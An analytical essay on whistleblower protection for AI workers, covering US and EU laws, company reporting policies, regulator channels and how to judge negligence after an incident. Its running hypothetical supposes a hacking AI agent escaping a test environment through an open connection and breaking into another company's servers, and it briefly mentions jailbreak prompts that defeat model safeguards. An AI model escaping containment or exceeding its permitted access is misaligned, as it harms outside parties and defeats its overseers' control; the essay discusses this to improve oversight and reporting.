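Congress has usually protected whistleblowers one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* gives the examples of nuclear workers in 1978, federal employees in 1989 and, later, airline workers. No such law exists for AI, so an AI engineer has to look to laws written for other purposes.

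The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed, protects employees who report certain kinds of fraud or breaches of SEC rules. It applies mainly to publicly traded companies. The engineer might be able to use it if her company had told investors that its test environments were completely isolated, but the law would not cover the warning alone.

Protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act depends heavily on who counts as an employee. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many of them because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress extended coverage to subsidiaries' employees in 2010. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Act could also protect employees of a public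 company's contractors.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the SEC's whistleblower rewards and added another ban on retaliation. Paul Somers, an executive at Digital Realty Trust, reported suspected breaches of securities law to senior managers but not to the SEC, and the company dismissed him. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Dodd-Frank ban protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who first gives her company a chance to fix the problem therefore lacks this protection until she reports to the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley does cover internal reports, but Somers had missed its deadline for filing a complaint.

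Another law, 41 U.S.C. 4712, comes closer to covering the engineer's case. It protects employees of most federal contractors and grant recipients who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to certain officials, to Congress or to managers responsible for investigating misconduct. Several AI developers sell their models to the government, so some of their employees may already have more protection than they realise. It is less clear whether the law would cover a warning about a test unrelated to the company's government work.

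### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The federal bill closest to filling the gap is the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, also known as S. 1792. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors at any company, whatever its size and however much computing power it uses. They could report three things:

1. a violation of federal law connected with AI;
2. a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
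3. a security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI, by theft or otherwise.

The bill sets no minimum number of deaths and isn't limited to particular kinds of accident. It also covers national security, which helps the engineer because an agent that broke into a defence contractor's computers might not injure anyone.

However, the words "failure to appropriately respond" could leave an early warning unprotected. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to remove them. They object that nobody has defined an appropriate response, that no comparable federal law has such a requirement, and that an employer could cite almost any response as a defence. They also say the whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequate response. This slightly overstates the burden, since the bill protects anyone who reasonably believes there has been a violation, but the whistleblower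 would still need reasonable grounds for believing both.

The problem is worst on the day the engineer first tells her manager about the open connection. The company has not yet had a chance to respond, so there may be no failure to report. If the manager fires her that afternoon, the company could argue that she had reported only a danger. Requiring employees to give the company time to respond might make sense before they go to an outside authority, but the bill applies the same wording to reports inside the company.

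She might do better to rely on the bill's protection for reporting security lapses. If the open connection could also let an intruder copy the model, she could report it without showing that the company had responded badly. Showing only that the agent itself could get out might not be enough, because the bill refers to a "person" acquiring the technology.

The bill would protect outside evaluators less than contractors. It defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work, but in many cases the researchers are employed by an evaluation organisation that the developer gives access to a model without paying. The bill would stop the organisation from dismissing a researcher for reporting the developer, but the developer could still cut off her access. Gitau and colleagues propose to protect anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also extend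 the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. Under its current text, an engineer who reported only a breach of SB 53 would have to rely on California law.

### Where the federal proposals stand

None of the federal AI proposals had become law at the start of December 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced S. 1792 on 15 May 2025, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the US House of Representatives the same day. According to Legal 500, Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects, but the bill remained pending.

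In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as essential. They also say the amendment added contractors, but S. 1792 already covered them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still negotiating the final defence bill at the end of November. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers.

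Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much larger proposal, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Its whistleblower section would protect only people who report violations of federal law. Bullock considers the section nearly redundant, because California and other states already protect such reports. He adds that Trahan's office has signalled it may be willing to fix it.

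The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters under the bill. General employment laws such as section 1102.5 would probably survive. But if a court decided that Congress had overridden SB 53's whistleblower sections, the engineer would lose her protection for reporting a catastrophic risk, and the federal law would protect her only if she could identify a violation.

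Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills. The one on the most powerful models, the FRONTIER Act, has been before the House Energy and Commerce Committee since 23 July 2026. Saxena's summary lists duties to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review, but no protection for employees. Lau and colleagues report that by the end of November Trahan was reworking the bill to override only state AI laws less strict than it, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Strict duties on companies would help whistleblowers even if the bill had no section on whistleblowing, since an employee in California could report a breach of those duties under section 1102.5.

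### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects a wider group than any of the American laws. It covers contractors and the people who work for them, unpaid trainees, shareholders and people who learned of a breach while applying for a job. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report. LawAI regrets that SB 53 has no protection for relatives, because in the San Francisco area both partners in a couple often work in AI. An engineer normally relies on the Directive through the national law of the EU country where she works, so an engineer in San Francisco probably couldn't use it just because Europeans use her company's model.

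Since 2 August 2026 the Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Before then, someone reporting an AI problem could rely on the Directive only if the problem breached EU rules in another field it covered, such as product safety, data protection or network security.

An engineer in Paris wouldn't have to wait for the agent to escape before reporting, because the Directive covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to occur. It also covers attempts to conceal breaches, and conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it. But the report must still relate to an existing rule of EU law.

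The AI Act may supply one for the most capable general-purpose models. It requires their providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from development, and to keep the models adequately secure. The engineer could argue that running a hacking test with a known internet connection breaches this duty. The company would reply that the Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is when such tests often take place. It is unclear how the two provisions interact, so her argument is stronger if the company already sells the model.

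### Employees who act together

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 bars American employers from punishing employees for acting together to improve their working conditions, even if the employees have no union. If the engineer and three colleagues complain that they have one day to do a week's safety checks, the Act probably protects them. Unlike SB 53, it can also protect them if they take the complaint to a journalist.

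A warning that the agent might harm strangers is different because it isn't about the engineers' own working conditions. An engineer who acted alone would also have little protection, unless she was raising a shared complaint or trying to persuade others to join her. In a 1953 case, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. Engineers who publicly call a model unsafe without connecting this to their working conditions could similarly lose protection.

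The Act also excludes independent contractors, supervisors and managers. A researcher who can hire people or assign their work may count as a supervisor, even if she spends most of her day writing code. These exclusions leave many of the senior staff who know most about a model outside the Act's protection.

### How broad a danger standard should be

If the law protects only reports of illegality, the engineer's protection depends on whether she can find a rule that covers the danger. If two engineers found the same open connection at different companies, perhaps only the one whose employer had published a detailed framework would be protected. Bullock objects to such laws for the same reason as the Right to Warn letter, and the engineer's case supports the objection because everything the company has done so far might be legal.

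If the law protected every report of danger, an employee who expected to lose her job for poor work could raise an alarm to make her dismissal look like retaliation, and an authority could receive more warnings than it could examine. These problems may be worse in AI than in other industries, because some respected scientists think that advanced AI could kill everyone. Almost any AI researcher could cite their views as reasonable grounds for believing that her employer's work is dangerous.

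The words "substantial and specific" are meant to exclude claims as general as that. Federal courts have applied them to government employees for decades, and two cases show roughly which warnings qualify. In *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court refused to protect a prison psychologist who had complained that his prison camp lacked a room for watching suicidal inmates, because it considered the danger too speculative. In 2010 the same court protected a warning by Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, that accidents were increasing on a parkway often patrolled by two officers instead of the recommended four. In her case, the court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be.

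A researcher who reported only that superintelligent AI might one day destroy humanity would probably not meet this standard. The engineer would have a much better chance, since she can identify the program, the open connection, the agent's earlier results and the date of the test. But *Herman* also shows that the standard can exclude a sensible warning. A court that knows little about AI might call the risk of an escape speculative until one has happened.

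SB 53's thresholds still leave uncertainty, although they look more precise. The engineer can show that the connection is open, but neither she nor a judge can calculate how many people an escaped agent would hurt. She would have to argue about the number of possible victims when the urgent question is whether someone should close the connection. That number is a poor test of whether a warning deserves protection, but Luskin's claim that the Act is "all but unusable" goes too far. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the risk is catastrophic, and reporting most breaches of SB 53's own rules requires no estimate of deaths.

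Unfounded claims also do little damage if the law protects only confidential reports to managers and authorities. If the engineer is wrong, someone spends a few hours checking a harmless connection, and the company can still dismiss her for poor work if that is the real reason.

The substantial-and-specific standard is therefore a better basis for an AI law than SB 53's thresholds, if Congress removes the requirement to show a failure to respond. That standard would protect the engineer's report but would not give the authority any new power to stop the test. LawAI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

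## How a report reaches someone who can act

Even if a law protects the engineer who found the open internet connection, her warning still has to reach someone who understands it and can stop next week's test.

A report goes through up to seven stages. Someone receives it (intake) and keeps her name from anyone who might punish her (identity protection). Someone judges how urgent it is and who should handle it (triage), checks whether it is true (investigation) and chooses what to do (decision). She should then hear what happened (feedback), and if the answer is inadequate, the report should go to someone more senior or more independent (escalation). A failure at any stage can look the same to her, because she sees only that the test is still scheduled.

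### Inside the company

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. Covered employees, whose jobs involve managing the risk of serious incidents, can use it to report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act's transparency rules. LawAI thinks older California law also protects other employees who report illegal conduct through the channel, but it is unclear whether companies will let them use it.

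Some reports go no further than intake because employees don't trust the people who receive them. OpenAI's reporting channel originally went through its legal team, which has a duty to the company, not to the person reporting. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a Compliance team now manages the anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) welcomes the change but says it is unclear how independent Compliance is from the lawyers and executives. SB 53 doesn't settle how independent the team must be, since it requires only a "reasonable" process and doesn't define the word.

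Anonymity is hard to keep even on a well-built hotline. OpenAI says it can't see the technical data that would identify someone who uses the Integrity Line, and Compliance can send the engineer questions without learning her name. But if only five people know about the open connection, and she has already complained about it in a meeting, her manager will guess that she reported it. LawAI expects that companies can often work out who reported, especially if they let few employees use the channel, and notes that SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid them to try.

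The Act also sets two standards of belief. An employee may use the channel if she reports in good faith, but it protects her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for her belief. Someone with a sincere but poorly founded worry can therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under the Act if the company identifies and punishes her.

Employees may also judge a hotline by how the company searches for the sources of leaks. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* relays a Wall Street Journal account that in September 2026 OpenAI's security team asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and the company then asked to see their messages on Signal, an encrypted app. The company was looking for the source of a suspected leak about a model's design, and nobody has suggested that it was tracing a hotline report. An employee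 who read the story might still hesitate to rely on a promise of anonymity.

How OpenAI handles a report depends on whether it is triaged as an allegation of misconduct or as an AI safety concern. For misconduct, Compliance aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who collects documents and interviews people. For a safety concern, Compliance and subject experts review whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

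The distinction is sensible because many safety concerns are disagreements about how much risk is acceptable, and an investigator used to looking for culprits is poorly suited to settling them. But the engineer also reported that a program in the test environment can reach the internet, a factual claim that someone has to check. Under the policy, the reviewers could conclude that the right managers are handling the matter even if no one has tested the connection.

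A person reporting a concern can improve the chances that it reaches someone who can act by naming the rule she thinks someone has broken. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but counts violations of law and intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. A skipped check could fall into either category, depending on whether someone skipped it deliberately or broke SB 53 by skipping it.

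After an investigation, the investigator discusses the findings with departments such as HR and agrees the outcome with the appropriate manager. This is a weak arrangement if that manager wanted the test to go ahead. For safety concerns, Compliance can take the matter to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy does not give Compliance the power to halt a test, and it sets no deadline for any of these people to decide.

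SB 53 requires the company to send monthly updates to the person who made the report. OpenAI promises an update within 30 days on reports of misconduct, but for safety concerns it promises only to say when the review has ended. AIWI points out that OpenAI's policy leaves out the monthly updates, though the law still requires them. Neither timetable helps the engineer much, because her first update could arrive three weeks after the test. Until then, she can't tell whether Compliance is working on the problem or ignoring it, so she doesn't know whether to go elsewhere.

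SB 53 requires the developer to share reports and its responses to them with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the requirement doesn't apply to that person. But this exception doesn't create an independent investigator. If a report accuses the chief executive, the chief executive may still be able to dismiss the people handling it.

AIWI found no mention in OpenAI's policy of the quarterly reports or a separate process for accused leaders. It also found no way for an employee to appeal or to take a rejected concern directly to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI may do some of this in practice, but an employee deciding whether to report can rely only on the policy.

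### Comparing the companies' policies

OpenAI published a three-page policy in October 2024 and replaced it with the current 13-page version in January 2026. AIWI judged that the new version significantly or partially addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. Anthropic's public policy is much narrower. It covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and according to AIWI, Anthropic handles other misconduct under unpublished policies. Employees can report anonymously through an outside supplier's software. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also mentions an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements. Google DeepMind had not published a policy as of January 2026.

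The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (November 2025) scored the companies' policies out of ten, assessing Google as a whole. The scores were based partly on companies' survey answers, and they predate OpenAI's current policy and the publication of Anthropic's.

| What the policy should provide | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy access for everyone it covers | 10 | 0 | 2 |
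| Strict confidentiality for the reporter | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| A separate channel for reports about executives | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Protection for reporting deception of evaluators or suppression of test results | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Investigators with enough independence, expertise and resources | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Written acknowledgement within seven days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A right to appeal the outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 |
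| Overall | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 |

The three companies' overall scores are nearly the same, and well above Meta's 2.2 and xAI's 1.0, but their weaknesses differ. The institute gave all three between 7 and 8 for how employees can submit a report, but only between 1 and 3 for how the company investigates it. OpenAI has since improved on acknowledging reports, at least those about misconduct.

Some of the high scores deserve caution. All three companies got full marks for protecting responsible disclosure to the media as a last resort, but OpenAI's 2026 policy discusses such protection only in its appendix for the European Union, and only as something the law may provide.

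Outsiders can make this kind of comparison only when companies publish their policies. AIWI has campaigned for this since July 2025, with the support of more than 35 signatories. At the launch, AIWI (2025) asked companies to publish their policies first and then evidence that they work, such as figures on how many reports a company receives and resolves, how many reporters later leave, and how much employees trust the system. None of the companies it rated had published such evidence. The request is not unusual, since a study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published statistics on whistleblowing.

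AIWI argues that a reporting policy contains no trade secrets and that publishing it lets outsiders find its faults. OpenAI's revised policy gives this argument some support because it addressed several problems AIWI had raised, though OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy when the criticism arrived. The number of reports would need careful interpretation, because the hospital research showed that an organisation whose staff report problems honestly can record more of them than one whose staff are afraid to.

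Evidence about whether employees trust these systems is limited. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and found that a large share didn't know about or didn't understand their company's reporting system. Some suspected a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel was a trap. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation", and a former insider said managers automatically learned who had taken the training on internal reporting. AIWI gives no percentages, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower organisation are probably more distrustful than their colleagues.

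A larger survey could improve on this. AIWI designed it with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers their concerns, what stops them from speaking up and which channels they would use. Because the survey is anonymous, it includes questions that only someone inside these companies should be able to answer. AIWI had not published the results by June 2026.

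### The EU AI Office

A public authority has no stake in a product launch, but to act, it needs to understand the report and have some power over the company. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened a reporting tool for insiders on 24 November 2025. AIWI calls it the first of its kind in the world.

People with a professional connection to an AI provider, including contractors and shareholders, can use the tool. They can report anonymously in any official EU language, attach documents and receive replies through a secure inbox. According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three staff members receive all the reports and need the reporter's consent before they share identifying information with anyone else. AIWI advised the AI Office on the channel's policies, so it isn't a neutral source, and it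 acknowledges that it can't verify how well the protections work in practice.

The AI Office's deadlines are more specific than any company's. It has seven working days to confirm receipt, 14 working days to tell the reporter whether it is competent to handle the case, and three months to give feedback, or six in exceptional cases (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). These deadlines suit a complaint about inadequate documentation. If the engineer reports on Monday and the test is the following Monday, the test could be over before anyone confirms that her message arrived. The AI Office can move faster, but in an emergency a reporter needs a phone number that someone answers the same day.

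Members of the public have a separate complaint form, which requires a name and contact details. The European Commission does not accept complaints on this form about Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which contain the main duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. Insiders at these companies, however, can report breaches of those duties anonymously.

The AI Office is fairly well equipped to act on a good report. It has specialist staff, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, require a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million, while under SB 53 it is $1 million per violation. But the Commission's powers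 are new, and AIWI considers its ability to enforce the rules unproven. The powers are also less certain to apply to tests of a model that isn't yet on the market.

Insiders outside the EU can also use the tool. An engineer in California would benefit from the AI Office's confidentiality and expertise, but the Directive usually wouldn't protect them.

### California's Attorney General

Under SB 53, an employee's warning of catastrophic risk goes to the Attorney General, whose office runs a whistleblower hotline. The office refers calls to whichever government authority seems appropriate, and that authority reviews them and may investigate. LawAI notes that neither the hotline nor the state's other external channels have to offer anonymity or confidentiality.

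A company's own incident reports go to a different agency, the Office of Emergency Services. The company must file them within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Suppose an agent escapes and the company reports minor damage to that office, while an engineer tells the Attorney General that the agent reached a hospital. Each office then has only one account, and neither will see the contradiction unless they share their reports. The engineer can also report to the Office of Emergency Services if she believes someone has broken the law, but SB 53 doesn't let her warn that office about a catastrophic risk that involves no violation.

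LawAI wants the two offices to work closely together and to have access to people who can evaluate AI risks. Even then, they would have less power than the European Commission. The Office of Emergency Services has no clear authority to make a company change what it is doing, and the Attorney General's mandate is uncertain unless someone has broken a law. If a danger is urgent but may be legal, the engineer's own company is still the recipient most able to stop the test.

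### Asking for advice first

An employee may want to know whether her worry makes sense before she reports it. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders put anonymous questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. The insider and AIWI choose the experts together. An engineer could ask, for example, how likely a capable hacking agent would be to find and use an unintended internet connection, without naming her employer or the model.

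The quality of the answer depends on how much detail she gives. An expert who doesn't know how the agent performed in earlier tests might wrongly reassure her, but an unusually specific question could identify her company. Still, the answer could spare her a needless dispute with her manager, or give her better evidence if she decides to raise the concern.

A lawyer can advise an insider on what will happen to her if she reports. The lawyer can check whether a law covers the report, whether her share agreement lets the company take anything back, and which documents she can safely keep. AIWI recommends talking to an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern, even internally. It can put insiders in touch with lawyers who work for free, and it offers grants for legal defence. The main drawback is delay, so someone who finds an urgent danger may have to report it before getting proper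 advice.

### Going public

James Ball, who reported on Edward Snowden's documents for *The Guardian*, writes in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that whistleblowers typically raise a problem informally, often more than once, and nearly all then try an official channel before they approach a journalist or legislator. AIWI found the same order in six AI cases where the whistleblower's name is public. In each case, some change followed at the company. Microsoft, for instance, updated safety features in Copilot Designer after the complaint by its engineer Shane Jones, described earlier. These six well-known cases can't show how often going public works, because they are unlikely to include disclosures that nobody noticed.

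The EU Directive protects public disclosure when other routes have failed or would be unsafe, or when the danger is imminent or obvious. A company has up to three months to respond to an internal report, and an authority has another three, or six in some cases. Someone who tries both in turn could wait up to nine months before a lack of response alone entitles her to go to a newspaper. With a test next week, the engineer would have to rely on the exception for imminent danger and be ready to defend her judgement in court. She wouldn't have even that exception in California, because SB 53 doesn't expressly protect public disclosure in any circumstances.

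Some employees go public with an opinion without disclosing any documents. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that his current and former employers were "gambling with our lives". His warning didn't depend on a secret test result, and the concern was already familiar to his colleagues. One of them wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times and based partly on interviews with a dozen employees at several companies.

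The resignation nevertheless changed what people were willing to say publicly. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted the same day that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with warnings, and some employees pressed executives for a pause. Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his essay calling for slower development. The resignation was only partly responsible, because the Hugging Face break-in had already led researchers at several companies to meet and discuss what to do.

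A resignation of this kind is easier to defend than a leak, but it gives an authority less to investigate. An inspector can check whether a test environment has an open connection, but can't do much with a researcher's estimate that everyone might die. Resigning also ends the person's access to the evidence and leaves the company without someone who might have objected to the next launch.

Another departing researcher described the trade-off. *Why I left Google DeepMind* promises never to quote anyone's private words without permission and otherwise relies on the writer's own actions, public information and official communications. The writer says these limits meant cutting material that would have supported the argument, and warns that readers can't verify the descriptions of private conversations.

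Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, argues that AI is moving too fast to wait for governments, and that staff should object loudly and sometimes quit in public. He thinks companies respond because they fear losing talented people. In one of his examples, Anthropic said it would revise part of a proposed federal bill after public criticism, though he thinks the promised changes don't go far enough. Public pressure works best on decisions that a company can reverse and outsiders can understand. It is a poor way to get a misconfigured test fixed, because that mainly takes a technician.

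### Researchers outside the company

Independent researchers also find dangers by testing released models, but thorough testing can get them into trouble. To find out whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon, a researcher has to ask it to. The company's software may wrongly flag her as a malicious user and close her account, and the terms of service may forbid the test.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked companies to make a legal promise not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows their disclosure rules, and a technical promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. A criminal could claim to be a researcher, so they suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet applicants, and that researchers who lost their accounts should be able to appeal.

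The legal promise carries little risk for a company, because a court can look at what the person did. Someone who tried to use the model's weapon instructions wasn't doing good-faith research. The technical promise is riskier, because the company has to leave an account open before it knows what the person will do. Vetting therefore matters more for the most dangerous tests than for, say, a study of biased answers about job applicants.

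*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, with rules of conduct for researchers. It also proposed company disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws and include a safe harbour, and shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected. Internal channels can't replace that infrastructure, because the same prompt may work against several companies' models. A researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed, and one who tells them all separately has to find the right person at each.

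In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw to the company privately and says when she will publish, whether or not the company has fixed it by then. The deadline prevents the company from using secrecy to avoid the problem. For AI, she may have to publish different information at different times. After the customary 90 days, she might publish that a safeguard fails in 80% of attempts but withhold the wording that defeats it for as long as that wording remains dangerous. If criminals are already using the flaw, she should warn users much sooner.

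Companies now provide some reporting channels. Anthropic has an email address where users can report safety issues and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The address makes reports easier to send, but it doesn't protect the sender from retaliation by the company. AIWI thinks Anthropic's internal policy also covers research partners and evaluation organisations, which would let them report breaches of Anthropic's safety commitments through the same channel as employees.

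Evaluators with a contract can see more, but they depend on the company's staff to explain what they see. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its main technical contact when METR, an evaluation organisation, investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI had told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". OpenAI said in a statement that the researchers' safety concerns had played no part in the dismissals.

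Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the same statement, in which OpenAI also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and was committed to embedding them in the company. Those contracts could prevent similar disputes if they list what staff may tell an assessor and name someone who can approve other disclosures within a day. They should also let the assessor report an unresolved danger to an authority, because otherwise an assessor who finds the open connection can tell only the company that is about to run the test.

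### Choices in designing a channel

A rule that employees must report to their employer first, rather than choose where to report, gives the company a chance to fix the problem quickly and keep its secrets inside. A George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller fines and lawsuits. Those companies may simply have been better managed in other ways, but the finding gives managers a reason to welcome reports.

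The case for letting employees choose where to report is that the employer may be the problem, and that an employee who misjudges an exception to an internal-first rule can lose her protection. AIWI cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, though this doesn't prove internal reporting is more dangerous, since most people start there. Three-quarters of the people who received SEC awards in one year had first tried to fix the problem inside the company. The case for requiring internal reporting is also weaker because most employees already start there. Free choice, which California and the EU allow, mainly helps employees with a good reason to go elsewhere, and gives companies an incentive to run a channel that people would choose.

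A report can be anonymous, meaning the recipient doesn't know the reporter's name and so can't leak it, or confidential, meaning the recipient knows the name and promises to protect it. Knowing the name lets the recipient judge the reporter's expertise, call her in an emergency and help her if her employer retaliates. An anonymous reporter may also find it harder to prove later that she made the report. A two-way inbox removes much of the practical advantage of confidentiality, because investigators can question her without learning her name. It is probably best to let people begin anonymously and identify themselves once they trust the recipient. The option to start anonymously matters most inside a company, where the recipient and the person accused may share a boss.

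Reports can go to a single specialised office or to several recipients. A single office is easier to find and can build up expertise, and fewer people see confidential information. One insider told AIWI that a dedicated channel would be valuable if employees could feel certain that sharing information through it was "authorized and appropriate". But if that office is slow or overcautious, or lacks power over the company, the whistleblower has nowhere else to go. Having several recipients provides a backup, though each may assume that another is dealing with the problem.

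A state could combine the two by giving employees one office to report to and requiring that office to send a copy of each report to a second body, with a record of who has to act and by when. The engineer would make one call. A specialist would ask about the connection the same day and contact someone at the company with the power to postpone the test, and the second body would see by the end of the week whether anybody had done so.

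## Telling honest error from negligence, false statements and suppression

Suppose nobody postpones the engineer's test. The agent finds the open connection, reaches the internet and breaks into a software company's servers before anyone stops it. A regulator, a court or the board of the engineer's company then has to decide whether people made an excusable mistake, took too little care, misled others or hid the danger. They can't tell which from the damage, because the software company would have suffered the same harm in every case.

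### Five questions after an incident

An investigator can get most of the way by asking five questions, in this order:

1. What did each person know, and when did they learn it?
2. What would a competent peer have done with the same knowledge?
3. Did a duty to report apply, and if so, to whom and by when?
4. What did the company tell the authorities, the victims and the public?
5. Did anyone hide or destroy information, or silence someone who had it?

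An investigator has to find out first what the company's speakers knew, and only then judge whether their statements were lies. A statement that later proved wrong may have been the best anyone could say at the time.

People in a company learn about an incident at different times. Monitoring software might record the agent's first outside connection on Monday. An engineer reads the record on Wednesday, her manager hears about it on Friday, and the chief executive hears the following week. If nobody reads the record for two months, the company's monitoring is poor. If the manager understands it and tells nobody, he has to explain why. If the chief executive knows and the victim hears nothing for another month, the chief executive has to explain the delay.

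The investigator therefore needs dated evidence about individuals, such as messages, access logs and meeting notes. Drafts are particularly useful because comparing the first draft of an incident report with the published version shows what somebody took out.

### Just culture and the substitution test

The second question, about the competent peer, has a long history in aviation and medicine. James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents, wrote a standard treatment of it in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). He wanted organisations to have a *just culture*, in which people can report their own mistakes without fear but know they will still be punished for recklessness or deliberate harm. Denmark's aviation law and the FAA's waiver, described earlier, apply much the same idea.

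Reason suggested a series of checks for judging someone who has contributed to an accident. The first are whether the person intended the harm, whether they were drunk or on drugs, and whether they knowingly broke a workable safety procedure. If the answer to all of these is no, the next check is the *substitution test*, which Reason took from Neil Johnston, an aviation psychologist. The test is to imagine replacing the person with someone of similar training and experience who could see only what the person saw at the time. If the substitute would probably have done the same thing, there is little point in blaming the individual, because the next person in the job will make the same mistake.

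For the escaped agent, an investigator could run something close to a substitution test by giving the environment's original settings to ten engineers from other companies, without telling them what happened, and asking whether they would approve the agent's test. If eight approve it, the company's engineer made an ordinary mistake and everyone needs a better checklist. If nine notice the open connection within minutes, someone was careless.

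David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who brought just culture to American hospitals, sorts conduct into three kinds. Human error is a slip, such as typing the wrong network address. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut whose danger the person no longer notices, such as skipping a check that has never found anything. Reckless behaviour is knowingly taking a large and unjustified risk. Marx would console people for errors, coach them out of shortcuts and punish recklessness. Shortcuts are probably the most common of the three in a company rushing to launch a model, and managers who praised the team for its speed share the blame.

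The substitution test works less well on companies than on people, because only a few companies run tests like these and they may all have the same bad habits. If every leading developer tested its hacking agents in leaky environments, each could defend itself by pointing to the others. An American court rejected that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Tugboat owners had lost barges in a storm because their boats lacked working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugs of the time had none either, but the court held the owners liable and observed that a whole industry may lag behind in adopting available equipment. The test should therefore compare a company with a competent peer, which may be better than a typical one.

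A substitute placed in the same overworked team may fail for the same reasons. That clears the engineer, but not the executive who decided how many people the team needed.

### The danger of hindsight

People who know the outcome of a decision find it hard to ignore when they judge that decision. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked participants about a city that could pay for precautions against a flood. Only 24% of those who judged the decision in advance thought the risk justified the cost. Another group saw the same evidence but also heard that the city had done nothing and a flood had followed, and 57% of them found the city negligent. Warning participants about hindsight made almost no difference.

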